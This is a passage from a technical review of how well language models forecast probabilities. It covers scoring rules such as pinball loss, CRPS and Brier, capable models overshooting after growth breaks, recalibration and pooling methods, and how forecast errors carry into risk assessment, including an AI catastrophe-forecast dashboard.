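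Calibration matters more for a model that always maximizes expected value, because any error in its probabilities carries over into its decisions. If it believes that a 1% flood risk is 4%, it will pay up to four times what the insurance is worth. Training in mathematical reasoning may remove the distortion between belief and choice, but the quality of the model's choices will still depend on the accuracy of its beliefs.

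A better test would link the two tasks by offering a model a choice between $100 if the river floods the house next year and $100 with a given chance. The researcher would vary that chance until the model chooses each option equally often. Because the prize is the same, the value function and the weighting function do not affect the comparison, as in the test of phrases by Wang and colleagues. The final chance is the probability the model acts on, which the researcher can compare with the probability it states for the flood.

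A preference for known odds over unknown ones could still bias the result. Most people have this preference, and all four main models in the study by Bini and colleagues showed it every time. Such a model would avoid the bet on the river, so its implied flood probability would be too low. A second bet that pays if there is no flood would reveal the bias, because the two implied probabilities would add up to less than 100%.

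## Upper tails of numerical forecasts

A health agency worried about measles can ask a model for the chance of more than 5,000 cases next month. It can also ask for the number of cases that next month's total has only a 10% chance of exceeding, which is the model's 90th percentile, or p90. A p90 of 5,000 is in effect a forecast of a 10% chance of more than 5,000 cases.

A model's p90s are calibrated if outcomes exceed them 10% of the time, and too low if outcomes exceed them more often.

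### Pinball loss and CRPS

Pinball loss scores a single percentile. If a model states the value q for level τ (0.9 for a p90) and the outcome is y, the penalty is

L(q, y) = τ · (y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ) · (q − y) if y < q.

A p90 forecast of 5,000 cases receives a penalty of 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 if the outcome is 6,000, and 0.1 × 4,000 = 400 if the outcome is 1,000. Raising the p90 by one case reduces the penalty by 0.9 whenever the outcome is higher and increases it by 0.1 whenever the outcome is lower. The two effects balance when 90% of outcomes are lower, so a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by stating its true p90.

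The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole forecast. It is twice the average pinball loss over all levels, as *ProbRes* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, defines it:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ L(F⁻¹(τ), y) dτ = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y is at most z, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The last expression is therefore the Brier score for one threshold z, added up over all thresholds. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) points out that CRPS, unlike the log score, stays finite even when a forecast gave the outcome zero probability. But CRPS has no upper limit. With an outcome of 1,000 cases, a p90 of 5 million has a pinball loss of about 500,000, compared with 400 for a p90 of 5,000.

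### More capable models at longer horizons

More capable models can do worse on these scores. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6. It measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from standard benchmarks, and calculated the index's rank correlation with forecasting performance. A correlation of +1 would mean that the more capable of two models always forecasts better, and −1 that it always forecasts worse.

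The main test in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. Computer players played each game, and the models received a written report of its history up to turn 60. The models then gave five percentiles, from p10 to p90, for quantities such as a civilization's treasury. The questions covered seven horizons, from 30 to 210 turns ahead. The games were new, so no model could have read about the outcomes.

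The correlation between capability and performance on CRPS was +0.67 at 30 turns and −0.42 at 210 turns (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02). The correlation was negative for the four quantities that often fall during a game: treasury, territory, population and number of cities. It was positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and for the overall score. Only the treasury result was statistically significant by itself.

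The p90 accounted for most of the change. For the four quantities that often fall, the correlation for its pinball loss went from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest, while the correlation for the p10 changed little. More capable models placed their p90s higher, in line with past growth, and incurred large pinball losses when that growth ended.

### Fast growth that breaks

To find out what causes the reversal, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model of susceptible, infected and recovered people. Infections grew exponentially at first, and a health measure later cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The team gave the language models the first 60 days as bare numbers and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62 for these epidemics, but +0.61 for series that grew linearly before a similar crash. For linear series, it stayed positive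 even when the drop was permanent.

Exponential growth makes the error from a wrong extrapolation much larger. Suppose a disease causes 100 cases a day and the number doubles every ten days. After 210 days, the trend would reach about 210 million cases a day. A series that also starts at 100 but gains 10 cases a day would reach only 2,200. If both fall to 50 instead, a p90 forecast set at the old trend has a pinball loss of about 21 million for the doubling series and 215 for the steady one.

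The experiments show that a crash after steady growth isn't enough to cause the reversal. They don't include cases where fast growth continues and bold extrapolation might improve forecasts. Merrill and colleagues expected no reversal in those cases and thought testing them would add little.

The pattern also appeared in historical data, again without labels on the numbers.

| Series | Forecast horizon | Rank correlation |
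|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Measles in US states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| The same measles data | 16 weeks | −0.42 |

Influenza showed no reversal. The correlation was +0.14 on modern data and +0.22 on historical epidemics, neither significantly different from zero. Merrill and colleagues attribute the null result to influenza's milder growth. They had specified fast growth with a possible break as the trigger for a reversal before testing either disease, which supports their explanation, although the historical influenza test included only seven models.

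### Too low on most series, far too high on some

The models' p90s, the values they gave a 10% chance of being exceeded, were usually too low. In the measles data, 79% of outcomes at 16 weeks exceeded the p90. For the four Freeciv quantities at the longest horizon, 39% of outcomes exceeded it. More capable models had better calibrated p90s in both cases, with rates closer to the correct 10% (correlations of +0.54 and +0.53).

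They did worse on pinball loss because some of their p90s were far too high. Since 21% of measles outcomes fell below the p90, overshoots add more to the total loss than undershoots only if they are on average at least 34 times as large. Errors of that size did occur. The average CRPS on measles was about 400 cases for the Mistral models but above 100,000 for o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3. A minority of huge overshoots seems to fit the measles figures better than the explanation from Merrill and colleagues, that high p90s increase the loss in common, routine seasons.

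Models also underestimated the chance of crashes. Lee and colleagues report that at the longest Freeciv horizons, about half of the treasury outcomes were below the models' 10th-percentile forecasts, although the models had given such low outcomes only a 10% chance.

### Why the Brier score reverses the result

On yes-or-no questions about the same Freeciv worlds, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45 between capability and performance on the Brier score. The type of question doesn't explain the difference. Merrill and colleagues converted the percentiles for the four quantities into probabilities of exceeding the typical outcome. For the same forecasts, the correlation was +0.50 using the Brier score and −0.51 using CRPS.

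A Brier score at one threshold doesn't measure how far a forecast extends beyond it. Suppose two models both give a 20% chance of more than 2,000 cases, but one has a p90 of 5,000 and the other a p90 of 5 million. If 1,000 cases occur, both have a Brier score of 0.04 at that threshold, even though a p90 of 5 million is absurd.

For measles, the Brier correlation was positive at all nine thresholds tested, up to the 90th percentile of the actual outcomes. Most of the excess CRPS error therefore probably comes from higher thresholds. The same set of forecasts can give too little probability to a bad season and far too much to case counts that never occur. Merrill and colleagues recommend evaluating forecasts with CRPS, the log score or Brier scores at many high thresholds.

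### Size and tuning in Llama-3.1

Models from different companies differ in many ways besides capability, so Merrill and colleagues also compared four versions of Meta's Llama-3.1, the base and tuned models at 70 and 405 billion parameters. Each version continued each of 100 artificial epidemics ten times. The table shows the results at 210 days.

| Size | Median CRPS, base | Median CRPS, tuned | Series on which tuning raised CRPS at least tenfold |
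|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |

Size and tuning each made the forecasts worse, and the combination was worse than either alone. In the smaller model, tuning barely changed the median but caused huge errors on many series. In the larger one, it also made the typical forecast worse. Even after the researchers dropped the highest and lowest scores, the large tuned model's average CRPS was 3.6 × 10¹⁶, although the epidemics were in populations of at most a million. At 16 days, the effect of tuning did not differ significantly between the two sizes. On straight-line series without a crash, all four versions had similar scores at 210 days.

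The tuned versions had gone through instruction training, safety training and preference tuning, so the comparison can't attribute the damage to any one of these. The models also continued a bare list of numbers, without the chat format that the tuned versions were trained on. Merrill and colleagues chose this method because base models don't reliably answer structured questions. It rules out the five-percentile format as the cause of the overshoots, but provides little evidence about how a tuned model would answer an ordinary question about an epidemic.

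### Telling models what the numbers are

Naming the country and the starting date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the domain also weakened the reversal for house prices, measles and the artificial epidemics, but had no effect for hyperinflation. A general warning that the trend might not continue didn't help on COVID-19 and helped only slightly on hyperinflation.

Four of the models identified the hyperinflation in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly, so they didn't lack knowledge of these crises. When forecasting Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilize them, but it still followed the trend and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

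The improvement on COVID-19 may partly reflect leakage, since a model given the country and date can reproduce outcomes from its training data. The correlations also only compare models with each other, so a less negative value could mean that capable models improved or that weaker ones got worse.

### Reasoning, selection and scoring

In the experiments on artificial epidemics and historical data, nearly all the models capable of reasoning ran at their lowest reasoning setting or with reasoning off. To address this limitation, Merrill and colleagues cite the Freeciv results. Among the 11 models that reasoned by default, the correlation at the longest horizon was −0.56, stronger than the −0.42 for all models, though with so few models it was not quite significant. They also reran 300 measles series with extended reasoning for three leading models. The correlation across all models changed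 by less than 0.03 at 16 and 20 weeks, although reasoning improved some forecasts at shorter horizons. This rerun used the version that named the disease, in which the reversal was already weak, and they acknowledge that only a full rerun would settle the matter.

Reasoning may change forecasts less than one would expect. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that models' forecasts were largely fixed before reasoning began. The models they studied were tuned for forecasting, so the finding may not apply to general models extrapolating a list of numbers.

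Selection is a more serious problem for three of the data sets. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because the trend had broken. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that if forecasts are judged only after a catastrophe, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy. A model that predicted the collapse of every boom would have looked excellent on these series. Merrill and colleagues accept that the data can't show how often models fail this way in use, and they point to measles, where they included every state and season with enough data and a peak of at least 50 cases. But measles rises and falls every season, so a break was almost certain there too, and the result doesn't show how models compare when growth usually continues.

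The confidence intervals for Freeciv and measles barely exclude zero, and many of the models are closely related. But when the analysis included only the most capable model from each of 16 release lines, the correlations strengthened to −0.68 for Freeciv and −0.53 for measles.

The penalty for a forecast that is too high also depends on whether the score uses raw or logarithmic values. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) calculates CRPS on the logarithm of cases to limit the influence of extreme forecasts during exponential growth. If 1,000 cases occur, the pinball loss for a p90 of 10 million is about 100 times that for a p90 of 100,000 on the raw scale, but only twice as large on the log scale. Merrill and colleagues reply that the size of the overshoot is the failure they want to measure. That is a fair reason to use the raw scale,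 but a planner would probably discard a forecast larger than the population, so the raw average may exaggerate the practical harm.

### Other tests of numerical forecasts

A later benchmark on the same game, *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite relationship. It tested 11 mostly newer models, all with reasoning on, at horizons from 60 to 300 turns. Their skill at forecasting quantities rose with a general capability index, with rank correlations of +0.84, +0.67 and +0.92 in three settings. But the benchmark scored treasury and population on a log scale and capped how much a bad forecast could count, so the difference could come from the newer models, from reasoning or from the scoring. Scoring the same forecasts with raw CRPS would help separate these explanations.

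Newer models also generally did better than older ones from the same company at forecasting real quantities, but they remained overconfident. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The models could search a collection of news articles, but their intervals contained the outcome only 61.5% to 79.1% of the time. More reasoning usually helped, raising Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%. In the three models tested at several confidence levels, coverage fell further below the requested level as that level rose from 80% to 95%.

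Coverage was also worse for larger quantities. For most models, it was above 80% for outcomes between 1 and 10 but below 65% for outcomes above 100,000. Part of this decline may be an artifact. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome biases an evaluation even when the forecasts are calibrated. A disproportionate number of large outcomes turned out higher than anyone had reason to expect.

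These tests of language models went no higher than the 95th or 97.5th percentile, and Merrill and colleagues stopped at the 90th. A forecast with a 90th percentile of 5,000 cases could have a 1-in-1,000 level of 6,000 or 500,000. *t0* (2026) illustrates the danger of assuming that a model can forecast more extreme percentiles than those it was built for. This specialized time-series model was built to give percentiles between the 10th and the 90th, and it returns the nearest of these when a user requests one outside that range. Outcomes therefore exceeded its stated 99th percentile 10.7% of the time.

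## Recalibrating extreme forecasts

A developer can correct a model's probabilities by retraining it with a scoring rule or by adjusting its answers without changing the model. The second approach, recalibration, takes little compute and needs no access to the model's internals. However, an adjustment can improve the average score on past questions while making forecasts of rare events worse.

### Platt scaling and extremizing

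A common rule is Platt scaling:

p′ = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

In this formula, p is the model's forecast, p′ is the corrected forecast, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds back into a probability. The constants a and b are the calibration slope and intercept, used here to correct the forecasts rather than to describe their errors.

Extremizing moves forecasts away from 50% with a formula that looks different:

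p′ = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a), with a > 1.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) shows that extremizing a forecast p with the formula p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a) is Platt scaling with an intercept of b = 0. Dividing the numerator and denominator by p^a gives 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^a), which equals σ(a · logit(p)) because (1 − p)/p = e^(−logit(p)). Extremizing therefore raises the odds to the power a. Multiplying p^a by a constant d in the numerator and denominator changes the intercept to b = ln d.

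The AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, has several agents search the news and forecast independently. It combines their forecasts and then applies Platt scaling with a = √3, or about 1.73. Alur and colleagues took this value from a 2022 paper by Neyman and Roughgarden instead of fitting it, to avoid tailoring it to their test questions.

| Stated | After correction | Reduced by a factor of |
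|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 2.2% | 4.6 |
| 2% | 0.12% | 17 |
| 0.2% | 0.002% | 94 |

The correction has little effect on a 40% forecast but a large effect on a small one. For the house with a 2% flood risk, it would cut the expected annual loss from $1,360 to $80.

Few outcomes are available to test the correction near zero, and errors there have little effect on the Brier score. Suppose the correction rightly moves one forecast from 40% to 33% and wrongly moves others from 2% to 0.12%. The first change improves the expected Brier score by 0.0047, while each of the others worsens it by 0.00035, so the one good correction outweighs 13 bad ones. Under the log score, a single bad correction worsens the expected score by almost four times as much as the good one improves it.

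### Opposite results from the same correction

On 498 questions from ForecastBench, the AIA Forecaster's Brier score was 0.1140 with a simple average of ten forecasts and 0.1076 with Platt scaling. Some of this gain may come from a supervisor agent that investigates disagreements between the forecasts, because the full system with the supervisor also scored 0.1076. Extremizing the average log-odds without the supervisor gave a score of 0.1085.

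Alur and colleagues report that the largest improvements came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. This is good evidence for the correction in those ranges, but little evidence about whether a 2% forecast should become 0.12%.

They conclude that language models hedge, probably because of preference tuning. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 had to forecast in July 2024 whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-meter freestyle world record a month later. From the record's age, it put the chance of him losing it at about 0.13% a week, or roughly 0.6% over the month. After lowering its estimate by a point to cover unknown risks, it answered 97%. The √3 correction would reduce the remaining 3% to 0.24%, less than half the 0.6% implied by the record's age. The Paris Olympics took place that month, so some allowance above 0.6% was reasonable.

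*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, found no such benefit. It applied the √3 correction to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 newer ForecastBench questions, and the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The paper gives no significance test for this comparison, so the worsening may be due to chance.

The correction also made forecasts of events and their complements less consistent. The average squared gap between their total and 100% grew by 61%. For example, if a model gives 60% to both an event and its complement, the correction raises each to 67% and their total from 120% to 134%. Near 50%, the correction multiplies small gaps by about √3, so their squares roughly triple. Near 0% and 100%, it shrinks the gaps, which would hide an inconsistency without making either forecast more accurate.

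### Why the results differ

Averaging is probably the most informative difference. Suppose two agents start at 50%, find independent pieces of evidence, and each lower their forecast to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Together, the evidence justifies odds of 1 to 16, or 6%. But the average of their forecasts is still 20%, and the √3 correction brings it closer, to 8%. If both agents had read the same article, 20% would be right and the correction would introduce an error. So the best value of a depends on how much information the agents share, even if none of them hedges.

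Human forecasts fit this explanation, because they benefit from nearly the same correction despite never having gone through preference tuning. When Alur and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the median forecasts of superforecasters, the best value of a was 1.72, almost exactly √3. For their own system, it was 2.27.

Yuan and colleagues seem to have corrected single forecasts, although they describe the inputs as averages. The starting score of 0.1517 is the score for single runs, while the average of ten runs scored 0.1417. Single runs contain more random error, which extremizing amplifies. Multiplying every forecast by the same factor below 1 improved the Brier score by 1.2%, which suggests noise or a lean toward "yes" more than hedging.

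The models and questions differed too. Most of the AIA Forecaster's runs used o3 on questions from 2024, while GPT-5.1 answered questions from 2026. The prompt for GPT-5.1 also warned that scoring would penalize overconfidence. That warning should have encouraged hedging, so it can't easily explain why a correction for hedging failed. Leaked outcomes could have helped the correction in the first study, because partial leakage can look like hedging. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of their search results contained later information. They found that removing the suspicious forecasts hardly changed the Brier score, but they did not check whether this changed the best value of a.

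Other systems make the opposite error. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, all seven models tested stated overconfident probabilities, so extremizing those probabilities would have made their calibration worse. Because some models hedge and others are overconfident, no single constant can correct them all. The right correction depends on the model, prompt, number of runs and type of question, and anyone who changes one of these has to test the correction again.

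### Corrections fitted to outcomes

Instead of relying on a constant such as √3, developers can fit a correction to resolved questions. More flexible methods need more data.

| Method | What it fits | Data in recent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed √3 | Nothing | None |
| Platt scaling | a and b | 1,917 resolved questions |
| Platt scaling by source | a, b and an offset for each of nine sources | 791 outcomes from 400 questions |
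| Isotonic regression | A rising step curve | 1,917 resolved questions |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | A small language model | 7,824 resolved questions with human forecasts, plus 1,917 for choosing settings |

Platt scaling can fail near zero when it is applied to the probability instead of its log-odds. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* uses this version: p′ = σ(A·p + B). With A = 4 and B = −3, for example, no forecast can fall below 4.7%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 2% become 4.8% and 5.1%, which nearly erases a twentyfold difference in risk. These distortions hardly affect a Brier score, but they make the method unsuitable for rare events.

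**Correction by source.** Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, adds an offset δ for each source of questions, such as Polymarket or a database of economic statistics:

p′ = σ(a · logit(p) + b + δ)

A penalty on large offsets keeps offsets near zero unless the data clearly support larger ones. This matters for sources with few questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, one of the nine sources, contributed only ten questions, all of which resolved "no". Without the penalty, its best-fitting offset would be minus infinity, and every later forecast for that source would be 0%.

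The benefits were modest. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no clear overall gain from either ordinary or source-specific Platt scaling. In preliminary tests on Kimi K2.5, ordinary scaling raised the Brier Index by 0.72 points when the model had market prices and 1.48 when it did not, while source-specific scaling raised it by 0.98 and 1.80. Even the gains in the main comparison may be overstated, because Murphy fitted each correction on all the other records, which could include the same question with a different date.

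An offset can correct the model's lean toward "yes" on a source, but not forecasts that are too extreme, because all the sources share the slope a. Murphy reports overconfidence on Polymarket questions and underconfidence on questions from DBnomics, the economic database. Correcting both fully would require a separate slope for each. In the main system, however, a statistical tool answered the DBnomics questions without the language model, so the contrast is not evidence that one language model is underconfident on some sources and not on others.

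**Isotonic regression** assumes only that recalibration should not reverse the order of any two forecasts. It sorts past forecasts from low to high and finds the step curve that best fits the outcomes without ever falling. Wherever a group of lower forecasts came true more often than the group above it, the method merges the two and uses their average. It can correct errors that don't follow a straight line in log-odds.

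Isotonic regression is weak at the ends of the curve. If none of the 200 lowest forecasts came true, it maps them all to exactly 0%, whether they were originally 0.01% or 2%. If an event in that range later occurs, the log penalty is infinite. If the lowest forecast did come true, perhaps because of a clerical error, the method averages its outcome with those of the forecasts above it, which raises the recalibrated probability for all of them.

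Isotonic regression also transfers poorly to new questions. In tests by Alur and colleagues, it improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1097 when fitted to other questions in the same benchmark, but only to 0.1134 when fitted to a different benchmark. Platt scaling, which is less prone to overfitting, scored 0.1071 and 0.1104 in the same two tests.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression give two questions with the same forecast the same correction, unless the questions come from different sources. The **Beta-Bernoulli calibrator** in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* is a small language model that also reads the question. It blends five beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1, into a single distribution over the event's probability. The mean of this distribution is the corrected forecast, and its spread indicates how uncertain that forecast is.

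The calibrator can't learn the right spread from outcomes alone. A Beta(3, 2) and a Beta(30, 20) distribution both have a mean of 60%, so they get the same score whatever the outcome, although the second is much narrower. The researchers therefore also trained the calibrator to match the distribution of individual forecasts on Metaculus, or of prices over time on Polymarket. The calibrator needs this human data only during training.

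The calibrator's advantage over simpler methods appeared mainly on unfamiliar questions. On the two original platforms, the calibration error for Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 10.4 points to 3.4 with Platt scaling, 3.8 with isotonic regression and 2.7 with the calibrator. On questions from Kalshi, which none of the corrections had used for fitting, the error for Qwen3-32B rose from 9.7 points to 14.8 with Platt scaling and 14.1 with isotonic regression, but fell to 5.9 with the calibrator. Besides the model's own errors, the simpler methods had probably learned how often questions on the original platforms resolve "yes", and about 83% of the test questions on those platforms resolved "no".

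A forecaster trained on outcomes may not need further correction. Platt scaling raised the calibration error of one such model, trained with the log score, from 4.6 to 6.1 points.

These results don't show that the calibrator works for very small risks. The human forecasts were grouped into 100 bins, so 0.1% and 0.9% counted as the same forecast. The researchers also required both parameters of each beta distribution to be above 1, to discourage extreme predictions. With that constraint, a distribution with a mean of 0.1% would need a second parameter above 999.

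### Pooling forecasts of a rare event

The pooled forecast from several runs of a model depends heavily on the pooling method when probabilities are near zero. The log-odds average in this table is the mean of the ten forecasts' log-odds, converted back into a probability.

| Ten forecasts | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of 0.1%, one of 5% | 0.59% | 0.1% | 0.15% |
| Nine of 0.1%, one of 50% | 5.1% | 0.1% | 0.20% |
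| Nine of 5%, one of 0.001% | 4.5% | 5% | 2.2% |
| Nine of 5%, one of 0% | 4.5% | 5% | 0% |

A single high forecast dominates the mean, while a single very low one can pull down the log-odds average. If one of ten forecasts is 0%, the log-odds average is also 0%, even when the other nine are much higher. The median doesn't depend on how extreme a single outlier is.

The best way to combine forecasts depends on why one differs from the rest. Suppose nine agents find nothing unusual about a river and put the flood risk at 0.1%, while the tenth finds a report of a damaged levee and says 5%. If the report is correct, 5% is the best answer, and even the mean, 0.59%, is too low by a factor of about eight. If the report is about another river with the same name, 0.1% is right and the mean is about six times too high. No formula that uses only the ten numbers can distinguish these cases.

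Checking the facts behind a disagreement between forecasts can improve on their mean. The supervisor in the AIA Forecaster runs new searches to settle disputed facts, and replaces the mean only when its confidence in the update is high. This improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1125. A supervisor that reasoned over the forecasts without searching scored 0.1168, worse than the mean. Alur and colleagues found that models asked to combine forecasts in this way gave too much weight to outliers.

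Failed runs create another kind of outlier. Murphy counts a failed run as 50%, which has log-odds of zero. If four runs give 95% and one fails, averaging the probabilities gives 86%, while averaging the log-odds gives 91%. The problem is worse for rare events, as the second row of the table shows, where one failure in ten raises the mean probability from 0.1% to 5.1%. Discarding failed runs would avoid the problem.

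The mean of a set of forecasts is mathematically guaranteed to score at least as well as those forecasts do on average, under both the Brier score and the log score. The log-odds average has this guarantee only for the log score. These guarantees don't show which pooling method is best, because they compare a pooled forecast only with its own inputs.

The methods score almost the same on benchmarks. On ForecastBench, the mean of ten forecasts scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138 and a single forecast 0.1182. Murphy found that averaging log-odds performed slightly better. If the true risk in the first row is 0.59%, choosing the median instead of the mean adds only 0.000024 to the expected Brier score, even though the median understates the risk sixfold.

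Extremizing after pooling widens the relative gap between the two pooled forecasts. With a = √3, the mean falls from 0.59% to 0.014% and the log-odds average falls from 0.15% to 0.0013%, so a fourfold difference becomes elevenfold. Both results are far below any of the ten original answers.

### Caps and floors

Many forecasting systems restrict their probabilities to a range such as 1% to 99%. A floor protects against blunders, such as when a model misreads a question and rules out something that has already happened. With a floor of 1%, the log penalty for one forecast can't exceed about 4.6 nats. Without a floor, the penalty is 9.2 nats if an event forecast at 0.01% happens, and infinite if the forecast was 0%.

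Whether this protection is worthwhile depends on how often blunders occur. Suppose a model forecasts 0.01% and the floor raises the forecast to 1%. The floor improves the average log score if more than about 1 in 460 such events happen, and the average Brier score if more than about 1 in 200 do. A system that misreads one question in a hundred could easily exceed both rates. Clerical errors in a benchmark's recorded outcomes can also make a floor look useful, even when the forecasts below it were right.

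A floor on forecast probabilities erases the differences between risks below it. With a 1% floor, risks of 1 in 200 and 1 in a million both become 1%. If the same floor were applied to annual flood risk, every house, even one on a hilltop, would meet the threshold for a high-risk zone on American flood maps.

Murphy's system limits submitted forecasts to between 2% and 98%, even for types of question that had almost never resolved "yes", such as whether a measure of armed conflict would increase tenfold. The limit hardly affects the Brier score on these questions, but someone who used the system to estimate the risk of a tenfold increase in violence could overestimate it by a factor of 20 or more.

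The order of the steps matters when a system combines a probability floor with Platt scaling. If a 2% floor comes first, final forecasts can still fall below 2%, because scaling with a coefficient of √3 turns 2% into 0.12%. Scaling also can't restore the difference between original forecasts of 0.01% and 1.9%, because the floor has already raised both to 2%. If a 1% floor comes after the scaling, every original forecast below 6.6% ends up at 1%.

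A gentler alternative is to mix each forecast with a small allowance for blunders. If a developer believes that 1% of forecasts rest on a misreading, and that the event happens in half of those cases, the corrected forecast is

p′ = 0.99p + 0.005.

A forecast of 0.01% then becomes 0.51%, and one of 0.9% becomes 1.4%. This still limits the worst penalty and keeps the forecasts in the same order. But the allowance now makes up almost all of the smaller forecast, so the developer needs a good estimate of how often the system misreads a question.

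## Use of model probabilities in risk assessment

Insurers and regulators usually multiply a probability by a loss, combine it with other probabilities or compare it with a limit. An error that looked negligible on a calibration chart can then change the decision.

### Expected losses and chains of events

Suppose an accident at a chemical plant would cost $1 billion and has a true annual probability of 0.1%. The expected loss is $1 million a year. If a model's estimate is 1%, the calculated expected loss is $10 million a year, and a safety system that prevents the accident for $3 million a year appears worth buying, although it costs three times what it saves. If the model's estimate is 0.01%, the calculated expected loss is only $100,000 a year, and the owner would reject a system that costs $500,000 a year, although it would save twice that amount.

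Risk analysts often split an accident into steps that must all occur. If there are five steps and each has a 10% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the accident is 1 in 100,000. If a model assigns 15% to each step, an error of only 0.46 in log-odds per step, the estimate becomes about 1 in 13,000, which is 1.5⁵ or 7.6 times too high.

Hedging instead lowers the estimated probability of a chain of likely steps. Five steps with a true chance of 90% each have a 59% chance of all occurring. If the model states 85% for each, again an error of 0.46 in log-odds, the estimate for the chain is 44%. This is a quarter lower than the true probability, whereas the same error inflated the estimate for the rare chain almost eightfold.

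Overconfidence is most dangerous when the steps are failures of safeguards. If three independent safeguards each fail 1% of the time, all three fail together one time in a million. If a model's estimate for each is 0.1%, the combined estimate is one in a billion. Even one in a million is too low if a single flood can disable all three, because the failures are then not independent. Prompts about later steps therefore need to state that the earlier ones have already happened.

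### Rankings, thresholds and budgets

A model can get every probability wrong and still rank risks correctly by probability. Hedging, overconfidence and a bias toward "yes" all preserve this ranking, but they can change the order of the expected losses. In this example, both models assign a probability of 1% when the true probability is 0.1%.

| | Explosion ($1 billion loss) | Fire ($100 million loss) |
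|---|---|---|
| True chance | 0.1% | 2% |
| True expected loss | $1 million | $2 million |
| Hedging model's chance | 1% | 7% |
| Expected loss | $10 million | $7 million |
| Chance from a model leaning to "yes" | 1% | 17% |
| Expected loss | $10 million | $17 million |

Both models correctly rate the fire as more likely than the explosion. But the first model's hedging multiplies the smaller probability by 10 and the larger one by only 3.5, so the explosion wrongly becomes the bigger expected loss. The second model's lean multiplies both by roughly the same factor, so the fire remains the bigger expected loss. A manager with a fixed sum to spend on the worse of the two risks would therefore choose correctly only with the second model, but either model would badly mislead a manager who has to decide how much to set aside.

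Classification by threshold also depends on the absolute size of the predicted probability. *CredWise* (2026) describes a lending system that labels borrowers low-risk if their chance of default is below 15% and high-risk if it is 30% or more. If a model gave 16% to borrowers with a true risk of 10%, they would move from the low to the medium band, even if the model ranked all borrowers perfectly. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) advises lenders to calibrate models before deployment because miscalibrated probabilities distort both prices and risk bands. Both papers concern conventional statistical models, but thresholds work the same way on probabilities from language models.

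### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which language models forecast catastrophes. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the first four models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, which had the highest Epoch Capabilities Index scores among eligible models, with one model per family. Each week, each model does its own web research and submits probabilities with a short rationale, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The dashboard reports the median of the four forecasts.

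The main questions are about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. The table compares the models' forecasts, made on September 10, with an expert panel's answers to similar questions in May and June.

| Horizon | AI-caused, models | AI-caused, experts | Any cause, models | Any cause, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
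| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

For 2050, the models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The median of the four forecasts was 6%, so the middle two must average 6%, and since neither can exceed 7.5%, both must be at least 4.5%. Three models were therefore well above the experts' 2%, and one was below it. The forecasts imply between 12 million and 60 million expected deaths, so the choice of model could determine whether a safety program seems worth its cost.

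The set of models also changes as new ones overtake old ones on the index. If a model with a forecast near 7% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise even if nothing in the world had changed. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) gives the dashboard's 2050 figure as less than 5%, so the forecast may already have moved by more than a percentage point within weeks of the launch.

### The yearly risk behind the forecasts

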